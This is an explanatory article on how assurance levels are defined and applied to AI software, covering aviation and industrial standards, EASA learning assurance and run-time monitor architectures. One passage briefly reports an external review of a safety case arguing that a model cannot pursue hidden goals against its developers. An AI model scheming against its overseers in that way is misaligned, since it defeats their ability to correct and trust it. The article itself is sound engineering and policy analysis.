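# Assurance levels for AI software: how they are defined, chosen and reached

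## What an assurance level is, and why AI is hard to grade

An assurance level is a step on a scale that sets how much evidence a system or component needs, or how rigorously engineers must develop it, before anyone relies on it. Assurance means justified confidence that a system will do what it should, and nothing harmful, within its stated conditions of use. Aircraft makers, industrial firms and defence ministries have graded software this way for decades, because the strictest standard costs far too much to apply to every program, but some programs could kill people if held only to the loosest. These scales were developed for software that people specified and wrote line by line. Many systems now contain learned components, such as neural networks or language models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Regulators, engineers and auditors disagree about how far the old scales apply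 to these systems.

### From the stakes to the evidence

To assign an assurance level, someone judges what would happen if the software failed, or who might attack it. The level then determines the work developers must do and the evidence they must show. DASA, the Australian Defence Aviation Safety Authority, combines both steps in a single design requirement, under which aviation software must satisfy the objectives for the level set by the worst credible failure. In security, the level depends on the expected threat instead of the expected failure. In Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, the lowest level is for cases where the threats do not look serious, and the top levels are for cases where the value of the protected assets justifies the extra cost.

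*Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for makers of medical devices, gives the example of factory planning software that orders materials and sends them to the production line. In one version, a qualified person checks the materials before use and should reject any wrong ones, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. In the other, the software also does the checking, so a mix-up could foreseeably lead to an unsafe device, and the manufacturer rates the risk as high. The ordering code may be identical in both versions, but the rating changes because a person checks the materials in only one of them.

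The second step follows from the rating, since more risk calls for more objective evidence. According to *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, a manufacturer might run scripted, traceable tests for the high rating, while for a lower one a tester might explore the software freely and guess at likely errors. The FDA does not tie either method to a particular rating. Aviation is much stricter because each level has a prescribed list of objectives. Two schemes can therefore agree entirely on the first step and still differ a great deal in what a developer must do.

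### Four quantities that share one name

People use the word "level" for at least four different quantities, and a system can score high on one and low on another.

The oldest is criticality, or how bad the consequences are if a function fails. Car makers work it out from the severity of the harm, how often people are exposed to it and whether a driver could still control the situation. A criticality level doesn't show whether the safety work is adequate for those consequences. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to pursue hidden goals against its developers. The company had supplied an argument and evidence but no analysis of criticality, so the reviewers had no benchmark for judging whether the case was rigorous enough. Their own estimate pointed towards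 high criticality, partly because staff might use the model on products such as Search, Android and Chrome.

A level can also specify how strong an attacker the system must withstand. Common Criteria grades attackers by "attack potential", which can be basic, enhanced-basic, moderate or high. The grade depends partly on how much the attacker knows about the product. Attack potential has little to do with accidents, since a payroll server may face very capable thieves even though its failure would injure nobody.

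Another quantity is how confident anyone can be in a particular claim. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) sorts the support for a claim into four kinds: mathematical proof, data with its statistical uncertainty, a recorded decision by a person or body with the authority to make it, and an engineering assumption that rests on review, testing or past use. In that framework, only proof fully discharges an obligation. The other kinds satisfy it "with stated evidence", and the doubt stays on the record. Older standards tend to leave this confidence implicit. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, is meant to provide a level of confidence in safety that complies with airworthiness requirements, but the reasons its activities should produce that confidence are mostly unwritten. NASA ran a project to write them out as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by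 evidence, that a system meets a stated claim.

The last quantity is how thoroughly someone has checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, a small team spends weeks or a few months testing a model largely from the outside and takes most of the company's statements on trust. At the highest, several independent teams monitor the company continuously, down to the computing hardware. Moving up the scale gives outsiders better grounds for their conclusions about a company, including unfavorable ones, but does not itself make the company safer.

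The quantities are easy to confuse because schemes in use combine them into a single level. The seven evaluation levels of Common Criteria mainly describe depth of examination, from "functionally tested" to "formally verified design and tested", but they also specify how strong an attacker the product must resist. Both increase from level 4 to level 5, but only the examination gets deeper from level 6 to level 7, because the attacker is already rated "high". Combining the two is sensible, since an evaluator who has seen little of the design cannot vouch for resistance to a strong attacker. But a buyer who knows only the level number cannot tell which quantity accounts for it. The audit scale also combines them, since its top level must hold up even if the company itself is trying to cheat.

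Comparing labels between schemes is even less reliable. Level D marks low criticality in aviation but the highest criticality in the car industry. A careful commercial developer can reach level 4 of Common Criteria, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* describes level 4 of its own scale as infeasible today. A contract that requires "level 4 assurance" without naming the scheme therefore leaves the requirement almost undefined.

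### The learned component and the code around it

Even after a buyer has settled which quantity matters, an AI system is hard to grade because it contains two very different kinds of software. A driver-assistance system, for instance, has a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images, and a larger body of code that fetches the images, reads the speed and applies the brakes. The network is the learned component. The rest is conventional software, even if an AI coding tool wrote it, because a reviewer can still read it line by line.

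Much of the evidence behind established levels assumes that software's behaviour is written in readable code. In requirements tracing, for example, engineers link each requirement to the design and code that fulfil it. They can do this for the brakes by pointing to the lines that act when an obstacle comes within a set distance. But they can trace "detect pedestrians" only to a file of the neural network's parameters, which are numbers set during training, and nobody can readily point to the ones that carry out the requirement.

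Code review has the same problem. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a study of how the US military can get software that is both quick to change and trustworthy, observes that billions of parameters determine how a deep neural network behaves, so a human auditor cannot judge whether the model is safe by reading its code. The code is mostly repeated arithmetic, and loading different parameters into it produces a different component without changing a line.

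Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. Testers typically choose tests so that every line, or every branch, runs at least once. Coverage is an imperfect guide even in conventional software. The National Academies cite studies in which deployed programs had defects in code that the tests had run, but not in a way that exposed the fault. For a neural network, coverage is almost meaningless. Almost the same arithmetic runs for every image, so a single test photograph can execute practically all the code without showing how the network will handle the next one. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) lists traceability and suitable coverage measures among the difficulties for machine learning in aircraft.

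It is hard to make up for this with more tests. A tester of ordinary code usually groups similar inputs together and tries a few from each group, on the assumption that similar inputs produce similar behaviour. That assumption fails for neural networks, where a small change to an input can have a large effect on the output. An attacker can craft a change that no human would see but that makes the output completely wrong. According to the National Academies, such inputs often work equally well against several networks trained on different data for similar tasks. This weakens a standard engineering remedy, running two separately built versions and comparing their outputs, because both may go wrong on the same input.

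AI software is also hard to specify. Nobody can define pixel by pixel what a pedestrian looks like, so thousands of labelled images take the place of a written requirement. If few of those images show people in wheelchairs, the requirement is incomplete, and no document will show what is missing. Reviewers can check the data, and formal methods can help, but the reviewers must then judge whether a sample is good enough rather than whether a written requirement is clear. Language models can also give fluent but false answers, and a complete statement of correct behaviour is even harder to imagine for them.

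Established assurance practices still have some use for AI systems. The committee concludes in Finding 5-1 that practices for human-authored software also apply to software with machine learning. That seems right for the conventional parts of a system, including code written by AI. The committee cites studies in which roughly a quarter to two fifths of the code generated by early coding assistants had security weaknesses. Today's tools differ, but those were ordinary weaknesses that ordinary analysis tools can find. For the learned parts, the finding is in some tension with the committee's remark in the same chapter that design and code reviews may provide little evidence. The committee lists partial remedies, including training on adversarial examples and mathematical proofs of robustness, but notes that the proofs are hard to scale to large networks. It then recommends that the Pentagon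 sponsor a further study.

### Which property, for which mission, at what cost

An assurance level also has to apply to a particular property, such as safety or security. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) compared about 50 documents on AI assurance for MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and found that the documents' definitions often conflicted with each other or with established usage. Its own glossary gives workable definitions. A safe system does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A secure system resists unauthorised activities. A resilient system withstands disturbance from attacks, accidents or surprises and then returns to normal function, if necessary after a period of reduced service. A resilience measure is therefore any design feature or practice that prevents, detects, limits or recovers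 from failure or attack.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A survey drone that lands gently whenever it loses its satellite signal may be safe, but anyone with a jammer can still ground the whole fleet. Whether that matters depends on the mission. For a farmer, a grounded fleet means a lost afternoon, but during a rescue someone could die. The software and any test report are the same in both cases, but the criticality differs, and the expected attacker probably does too, so no one can determine the right level from the product alone.

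Evidence is expensive, and its cost rises steeply at higher assurance levels. The FDA's guidance takes a "least-burdensome" approach, in which validation should be no more burdensome than the risk requires. Common Criteria describes its scale as a balance between assurance and the cost and feasibility of getting it. Its level 4 is the highest that a developer can probably afford to retrofit to an existing product line, and level 7 suits only products with a narrow security function. For audits of AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* gives very uncertain estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an engagement at the lowest level and several million dollars a year at the top two. A team with a fixed budget can't afford depth everywhere, so it has to decide where depth is worth most.

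A system that will serve for thirty years spreads the cost of good evidence over a long period, which favours a higher level at the start. But it will also go through many more changes, and attackers will have longer to learn how to break it. The National Academies give the example of an encryption routine that is provably correct against its specification but later falls to a newly discovered attack, which recovers the secret key by timing the computation. The committee concludes that assurance reflects a moment in time and needs updating just as the software does. Retraining makes this problem worse for learned components, because new parameters may put much of the old evidence in doubt at once.

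Whoever buys the system has to deal with all of these considerations. In Finding 3-8 the committee concluded that higher assurance will become established in defence programmes only if acquisition staff can specify the levels of assurance that the various elements of a project need, and can evaluate the resulting evidence. Setting levels by element matters because a single level for a whole drone would be too strict for its maintenance log or too lax for its flight control, and would hide the difference between a learned component and the code around it. The committee also wants staff to recognise which components would gain most from early use of stronger tools, and to write those tools into contracts.

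This is a lot to ask of a contracting office, and the committee admits that it leaves a technical gap. The committee says, in effect, that both theory and practice need to advance before anyone can say how likely a whole system is to fail when one element has a mathematical proof behind it and its neighbours have only good test results.

### The main positions

Experts and developers disagree about how to set levels for systems with learned components. Some aviation and industrial specialists want to extend their existing safety levels to machine learning. Others would keep the learned component at a low level and rely on the conventional software around it for assurance. Security specialists tend to set the level by the attack that the system must withstand. Supporters of assurance cases would make a separate argument for each system, and some auditors would add a grade for how deeply outsiders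 have examined the developer. Advocates of formal verification, which is machine-checked mathematical proof that software satisfies a written specification, place it at the top of any scale. Others would field systems early and raise their assurance through updates, on the principle, which the National Academies also endorse, that any improvement in assurance is better than none. Some developers hold that enough testing, or a long enough record in service, can justify a high level by itself.

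## Applying aviation and industrial safety levels to machine learning

Aviation and industrial specialists who want to extend existing safety levels to machine learning start from the consequences of failure. If a landing aid steers an aircraft towards the wrong runway, the passengers are in the same danger whether an engineer wrote the faulty rule or a neural network learned it. The first step in assigning a safety level, working out the worst credible failure, therefore needs no change.

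Their other reason is that regulators have worked with these levels for decades, and suppliers have built their reviews, tools and contracts around them. American and European authorities both accept DO-178C, the airborne software standard, which saves suppliers much duplicated work. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that without a similar agreement on machine learning, developers may have to certify everything twice, at a cost that would probably keep the technology out of aircraft. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, whose industry would bear that cost, but their argument is still sound. Regulators would have to agree on a new scale for AI from scratch.

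### What the two scales require

DO-178C has five levels, and the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft determines which one applies. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A SIL applies to a safety function, such as closing a valve when tank pressure gets too high, and sets a range for how often that function may fail. The table lists the strictest level of each scale first, but levels in the same row are not equivalent.

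| DO-178C level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives (with independence) | Structural coverage | IEC 61508 level | Chance of failing when called on | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 (30) | MC/DC, decisions, statements | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| B | Hazardous | 69 (18) | Decisions, statements | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
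| C | Major | 62 (5) | Statements | SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| D | Minor | 26 (2) | None | SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None | | | |

Independence means that someone other than the author must check the work. Structural coverage counts the statements or branching decisions that the tests have run. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires testers to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. For an alarm that sounds when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, one pair of tests must change only the height and another only the gear.

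IEC 61508 limits the chance of failure per demand for functions that act at most about once a year, and the hourly failure rate for functions that act more often or continuously. Each higher SIL cuts the limit tenfold. These limits suit a valve, whose parts wear out at rates engineers can measure. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard recommends development techniques for it at each SIL. In both standards, a software level mostly determines how the developers must work.

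Four DO-178C objectives show how that work grows with the level:

| Objective | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements comply with system requirements | Independent check | Independent check | Required | Required |
| High-level requirements are compatible with the target computer | Required | Required | No | No |
| Developers write low-level requirements | Required | Required | Required | No |
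| The program complies with the low-level requirements | Independent check | Independent check | Required | No |

High-level requirements describe what the software must do, while low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. Level D does not require developers to write low-level requirements, which explains much of the drop from 62 objectives to 26. This exemption also determines how well a neural network can meet the standard.

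### Putting a neural network through DO-178C

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* tests on paper how far the existing rules can apply to machine learning. Konstantin Dmitriev, Johann Schumann and Florian Holzapfel went through DO-178C objective by objective for an image-recognition network at level D. They assumed that developers would train the network beforehand and then freeze it, because a network that keeps learning in flight raises additional problems.

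In the proposed solution, engineers first write ordinary textual requirements for what the network must do. Training then takes place outside the software process, and the finished network enters that process as low-level requirements. The network can fill this role because a programmer can turn its arithmetic directly into code, and DO-331, a supplement on model-based development, already lets engineers use design models this way.

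The authors found that developers can achieve every level D objective under that arrangement. Reviewers check the textual requirements, and testers run the program against them with normal and abnormal inputs. The usual procedures for planning, version control and quality assurance can also be used for a learned component at any level, although the datasets are much larger than the files these procedures usually handle.

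The problems start at level C, where someone has to verify the low-level requirements. If the network itself serves as those requirements, reviewers must judge whether its parameters are accurate and consistent, and trace them to the functions they serve. The authors consider that tracing unachievable. Testers also cannot show that their tests cover everything the parameters express. Running the network on test data could count towards some verification objectives, much as simulation does for other design models, but it solves neither problem. The authors also rejected treating the parameters as configuration data, because developers would then have to verify all the behaviour that the configuration file could produce.

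The network reaches level D largely because level D has no objectives about the inside of a program. That is defensible where a failure would be minor, and it means that low-criticality uses need no new regulation. But it is weak evidence that a network could reach the higher levels, because this one did not have to meet their harder objectives.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since agreed to something similar for a real product. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed far more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company deliberately chose a level D function, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along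 with test results. The FAA then approved a method for showing that the network complies with existing rules, but did not accept the network's small role in a larger system as a reason to relax the level D requirements.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a network that reads airport signs. Its developers first took it through level D, then upgraded it to the stricter level C by combining techniques specific to machine learning with "architectural mitigation", in which other parts of the system limit the harm from a wrong answer. The same classifier could need very different levels depending on its use. One version shows signs to the pilot, another can trigger warnings or automatic braking, and a version that helps to steer an autonomous aircraft could need level B or A.

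### What EASA adds for learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in writing objectives for the learned component itself. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, is non-binding guidance for early applicants. It keeps the aviation levels for criticality and adds a separate classification based on what the human still does.

At AI Level 1, the user takes every action. A Level 1A system presents information, for example by enhancing a camera image, and a Level 1B system also helps the user choose between options. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions while the user oversees it and can override it at any time. EASA calls Level 2A cooperation and Level 2B collaboration. At Level 3, the system has full authority. A person monitors it from a distance at Level 3A, and no user is involved at Level 3B. The 2024 guidance covers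 only Levels 1 and 2, partly because handing over authority raises the question of who is accountable.

A system with a low AI Level can still be safety-critical. For example, a pilot landing in fog may depend entirely on an image enhanced by a Level 1A system, even though the system never operates the controls. EASA therefore needs to classify systems by both AI Level and criticality.

EASA calls its main addition learning assurance. It covers the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component will perform well enough on data it has never met. For a camera system that detects runways, the process would go roughly as follows:

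1. Engineers write down what the detector must achieve and the operating conditions in which it must do so, such as the range of visibility, sun angle and runway width. EASA's objective DA-03 requires them to define those conditions as parameters.
2. They set requirements for the data (objective DA-04), including how complete it must be and how accurate the labels are.
3. They collect images that fit the stated conditions and divide them into sets for training, for tuning and for the final test. Someone checks these sets against the data requirements before anybody relies on them.
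4. They train the network and record each step, so that an auditor can later trace a given version back to its data. If the developers want credit for the training tools, they must qualify those tools too.
5. They measure the trained network on independent data, and check how it responds to noise, small disturbances and unusual situations.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse. After that, the ordinary software, hardware and system standards apply again.

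Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for the learning, so people call its version the W-shaped process.

Objective LM-04 is probably the most demanding part. It requires a "generalisation bound", a quantified limit on how much worse the network may perform in use than in development. A textbook bound gives the flavour. Suppose a detector errs on a fraction *e* of *n* test images that played no part in its training. If those images are independent samples of what the aircraft will meet, then with confidence 1 − δ the true error rate is at most

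*e* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

For 10,000 images and 99% confidence, the added margin is about 1.5 percentage points. That might be acceptable for an advisory display, but it is far too large for a detector that is allowed to fail only once in ten thousand approaches. Formulas that give tighter margins when errors are rare can help, but they still require independent and representative samples, and ten thousand frames from a few sunny landings are neither.

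### How the work scales, and where it stops

EASA's chapter on proportionality adjusts these objectives in two ways. First, the assurance level determines whether an objective is required with independence, required, or left to the applicant's discretion, much as in DO-178C. Second, each objective applies only from a certain AI Level upwards. Some start at Level 1A and others at Level 1B, 2A or 2B, where the system plays a larger part in decisions. An applicant therefore checks both the criticality and the human's role before planning any work. Where a domain has its own security levels, those can also scale the security objectives.

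Every applicant must do the full initial analysis, whatever the system's assurance level. This analysis covers the system's purpose, safety, security and ethical effects.

EASA will also initially accept supervised learning, in which the network learns from labelled examples, only up to level C on aircraft. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D, and EASA lists generalisation bounds among the objectives that current methods are not mature enough to meet. Designers can normally give one part a lower level if an independent part backs it up, but EASA does not yet allow this for items inside the machine-learning part of a system. It intends to revisit these limits as experience grows.

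When a network is too opaque for developers to meet all the objectives, EASA expects them to deal with the remaining risk by other means, such as an independent run-time monitor. They must also record data in service and keep checking that the assumptions behind the approval still hold.

### The industrial scheme

Industrial standards bodies have started with the safety function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. The report combines two classifications, one for how the AI is used and one for how well existing methods can handle the technology.

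The usage level shows how close the AI is to the safety function:

- **A1 and A2:** the AI is part of the safety-related system. At A1 it can make the function's decisions automatically. At A2 it can't, for instance because it only helps to diagnose faults.
- **B1 and B2:** engineers use the AI only during development, with the same distinction about automatic decisions in the function they develop.
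- **C:** the AI lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **D:** the AI lies outside the safety function, and separation prevents it from having any effect.

For example, a neural network might plan a factory robot's movements while a conventional light curtain cuts the power when someone steps through it. If erratic planning makes people cross the curtain more often, the network is at usage level C, because the curtain must cut the power more often than its designers expected.

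A component is in technology Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards. A small decision tree that a reviewer can read in full might qualify. A component is in Class II if existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and find additional methods to achieve them. It is in Class III if no such set of methods is known.

A developer can combine the technology class with the usage level to see whether there is a recognised route to approval. The existing standards apply to Class I technology whatever its use. Class II needs additional methods, with a justification for each. The report has no accepted route for Class III at usage levels A to C, but at level D the AI is separated from the safety function, so its class matters much less. The developer still needs a SIL, which depends on the risk that the safety function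 has to reduce.

The technology class depends on which methods engineers have, so a network could move from Class III to Class II without any change to its parameters if someone found a convincing way to verify it. Developers and assessors may well disagree about when that has happened.

EASA (2026) applies a similar idea to tools in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It proposes that a tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without such a check, the tool should meet a level that matches the risk. Under this proposal, teams that use AI to write conventional software may not need to qualify the AI tool if they verify its output in this way.

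### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Nearly all of this is still guidance or draft. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal rulemaking proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal is a general framework, and EASA plans to add requirements for particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses or a planned second proposal. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) concerns amendments to both the AI Act, to which the proposal responds, and the EU's basic aviation regulation.

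In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge).

Approvals have come more slowly than the industry hoped. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, later said that an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified in early 2026.

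SAE ARP6983, known in Europe as EUROCAE ED-324, is the industry standard that should put EASA's ideas into common practice. A joint committee of manufacturers, authorities and universities has worked on it since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the publication target, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's list of deliverables gave the end of 2026. There was no clear sign of a final edition by early October, so developers should still treat the text as a draft.

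That draft covers only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and only software up to level C. For aircraft, this matches EASA's limit. For air traffic control, the draft's limit is slightly higher than EASA's, because it includes the ground-system levels that correspond to level C, which EASA's 2024 paper excludes. The first edition does not cover information security or human factors.

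In industry, the technical specification TS 22440 is to succeed TR 5469. According to BSI, the British standards body, it keeps the same scope, including the three uses of AI, and also considers how security threats can affect safety. The main change is that TR 5469 describes methods, while the first part of TS 22440 is titled "Requirements". The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it in April 2026. Industrial developers don't yet have a finished set of requirements for learned safety functions.

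### Whether process objectives measure the right thing

Critics object that process objectives written for code may not measure what makes a trained model safe. In conventional software, the objectives are suited to catching human mistakes. If a programmer misreads a requirement, for example, a reviewer can find the error by comparing the code with the text. A network can go wrong because the training images contain few wet runways, or because it has learned to recognise the approach lights instead of the runway. A team could plan, record and review everything properly and still miss both problems, in which case the number of completed objectives would reflect the team's diligence more than the network's safety.

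The FAA shares part of this worry. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that the draft ARP6983 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA has described six characteristics on which it expects evidence:

- how closely the output agrees with the expected output
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operating conditions
- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its output
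- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

Applicants would set requirements for each characteristic and then show that the deployed system meets them.

EASA answers that it designed learning assurance for this problem. This method already includes measured performance on independent data, tests of robustness and a bound on generalisation, and it extends the assurance work to the data, where many errors begin. EASA also maintains that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. SAE International and EUROCAE defend ARP6983 in a similar way, describing their approach as performance-based. They point out that engineers must still analyse the hazards first and cannot use the document if that analysis gives a level above C.

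This is a good answer for levels C and D. The two authorities disagree mainly about emphasis, since EASA's steps do examine the trained network and the FAA's preferred measurements also need a sound process. A measured error rate means little if nobody can show where the test images came from, or that the developers kept them out of training.

Regulators have in effect conceded the objection for levels A and B. EASA says it set its limit because it has little operating experience with its own guidance and because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels do not yet exist. More documentation would not solve either problem. The old scale still correctly reflects how much is at stake when a learned component helps to fly an aircraft, but nobody has agreed what evidence would be enough at its top two levels.

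## Keeping the AI component at a low level and assuring what surrounds it

A designer may be able to use a neural network in a critical system without certifying it at aviation's top two levels. If a simpler part of the system can catch the network's errors and take over in time, that part needs the high level and the network can stay at a low one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in detail for this design in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They contrast this dependability perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which seeks assurance for the AI itself through careful training, analysis and testing. EASA's learning assurance is closer to the trustworthiness perspective.

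### The argument and where it is open to dispute

The argument, in the version that Bloomfield and Rushby revised in June 2025, runs roughly as follows:

1. Some failures must be extremely rare. No airliner of a given type should suffer a catastrophic failure in the type's whole operating life, which works out at about one failure per billion flight hours.
2. Testing alone cannot show that a failure is that rare, because it would take far too long.
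3. Engineers therefore need good reasons to believe that a critical part contains few or no faults, and they get those reasons by understanding how it works.
4. Nobody understands learned components in this way. Developers arrive at their behaviour by experiment, and success on the training examples is no guarantee of success on similar ones.
5. Designers should therefore expect the learned component to fail, and rely on simpler parts that they do understand to catch its failures.

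Only critical functions need failures to be extremely rare. For modest risks, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing and operating experience, backed by some analysis, can support an assurance case. A network that only suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot may not need a separate guard. Some developers also dispute the second step and think that a large enough fleet can supply the missing hours.

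The fourth step is the most contested. Researchers have begun to link particular clusters of artificial neurons to concepts that people recognise, and supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" hope to attach mathematical guarantees to AI systems. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the first effort far from what assurance needs and the second speculative. They seem right about large networks. The case is less clear for small ones, because engineers can sometimes prove that a small disturbance will not change such a network's output. But a stable output can still be wrong, and engineers need to know that a camera system correctly identifies what is there.

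The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a simpler part can detect when the learned component has gone wrong. This holds for only some tasks, which largely determines where the approach works.

### How run-time assurance works

Engineers call the usual design run-time assurance because the system checks its behaviour during operation instead of relying only on evidence gathered before release. The idea is older than modern AI. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues write in *ASTM F3269* that Seto and others proposed the "Simplex architecture" for control systems in 1998, and that Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001. In this architecture, a sophisticated controller runs the system while a simple, highly assured one protects it, which Sha described as "using simplicity to control complexity".

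ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, F3269, turns this idea into requirements for drones and, where suitable, other aircraft. Suppose a neural network steers a cargo drone that must stay inside a permitted area. A design that follows the standard would work like this:

1. The network outputs a steering command.
2. An input manager checks the data that the assured parts will use. It would reject a compass heading of 400 degrees, for instance, and compare related sensors with each other.
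3. A safety monitor compares the drone's position and movement with a trigger threshold, which lies some distance inside the real boundary.
4. While the drone is within the threshold, a switch passes the network's command to the controls.
5. If the drone crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, such as a basic autopilot that turns back or lands, and the switch passes on that function's command instead.
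6. If the drone returns within the threshold and the network's commands are acceptable again, the monitor may hand control back.

The system fails only if the drone crosses the outer boundary, so the gap between the threshold and the boundary must leave enough time to react. Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres per second, its position data are up to half a second old, the switch takes another half second, and the turn takes four seconds. The drone could travel 150 metres in those five seconds, so the threshold must be at least that far inside the boundary, plus a margin for wind.

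A fixed distance would be too crude for a fighter jet, whose room to recover changes constantly with its speed, height and attitude. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, instead have the computer keep predicting what would happen if the backup took over immediately. Let *h*(*x*) be a margin that is zero or more when the aircraft's state *x* respects every limit. Let *h*_b(*x*) be zero or more only in a small set of states, such as steady level flight, where the backup controller can hold the aircraft indefinitely. If φ(*t*, *x*) is the state after *t* seconds under the backup, the safety margin is

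min { *h*_b(φ(*T*, *x*)), the lowest value of *h*(φ(*t*, *x*)) for *t* from 0 to *T* }.

When this number is zero or more, the backup manoeuvre would respect every limit for the next *T* seconds and end in a state that it can maintain. The aircraft therefore always has a safe manoeuvre available, provided that the backup takes over before the margin becomes negative. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the mathematical model of the aircraft used for the prediction. The system, called Guardrails, also avoids an abrupt switch by blending the pilot's command with the backup's as the margin shrinks.

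### What the monitor and backup need

ASTM defines the coverage of such a system as the set of operating points where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can deal with it:

coverage = (all points the monitors cover) ∩ (all points the recovery functions cover).

If the drone's monitor works at every height but its emergency parachute needs 50 metres to open, the system covers only flight above 50 metres. The designer must either forbid low flight or add another recovery function for it. Coverage also has to include the right hazards, since even a perfect boundary monitor won't prevent a collision with another drone.

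The backup needs a safe state to aim for and must be ready whenever the monitor triggers it. Designers also have to limit false alarms and rapid switching between the AI component and the backup. A threshold that triggers too early may be safe, but a drone that often abandons its deliveries is of little use to operators.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and backup must have the assurance level that the learned function would otherwise have needed. If a failure of the learned function could be catastrophic, they all need level A. But these parts can be much smaller and simpler than the network, which may make a formal proof of the monitor's code practical. The standard is also meant to let developers upgrade the network after certification with little change to the approval.

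### What independence is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a learned component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses one such error in 10,000. If the monitor's misses have nothing to do with the causes of the errors, the two rates multiply:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

That is one unhandled error in ten million hours, which is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in the industrial standard, even though nobody would trust the component alone.

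But the two parts may fail together. The drone's network and monitor might use the same satellite receiver, for example. If the receiver reports a position two kilometres away from the true one, the network could steer out of the permitted area while the monitor calculates that the drone is safely inside. Let *c* be the share of the component's errors with a cause that also blinds the monitor. The monitor misses all of those errors and one in 10,000 of the others, so the hourly rate of unhandled errors is

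0.001 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.0001].

| Share of errors with a common cause | Unhandled errors per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| 0.01% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 million hours |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 910,000 hours |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,000 hours |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |

If only 1% of errors have a common cause, the system's failure rate is about a hundred times higher than simple multiplication gives, and just too high even for SIL 1. Improving the monitor so that it missed one ordinary error in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000 would reduce that rate by less than 1%. A separate source of position data would reduce it far more.

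The table also shows why ASTM tells designers not to substitute run-time assurance for good design of the learned component. If the network made an error every ten hours, every rate in the table would be a hundred times higher.

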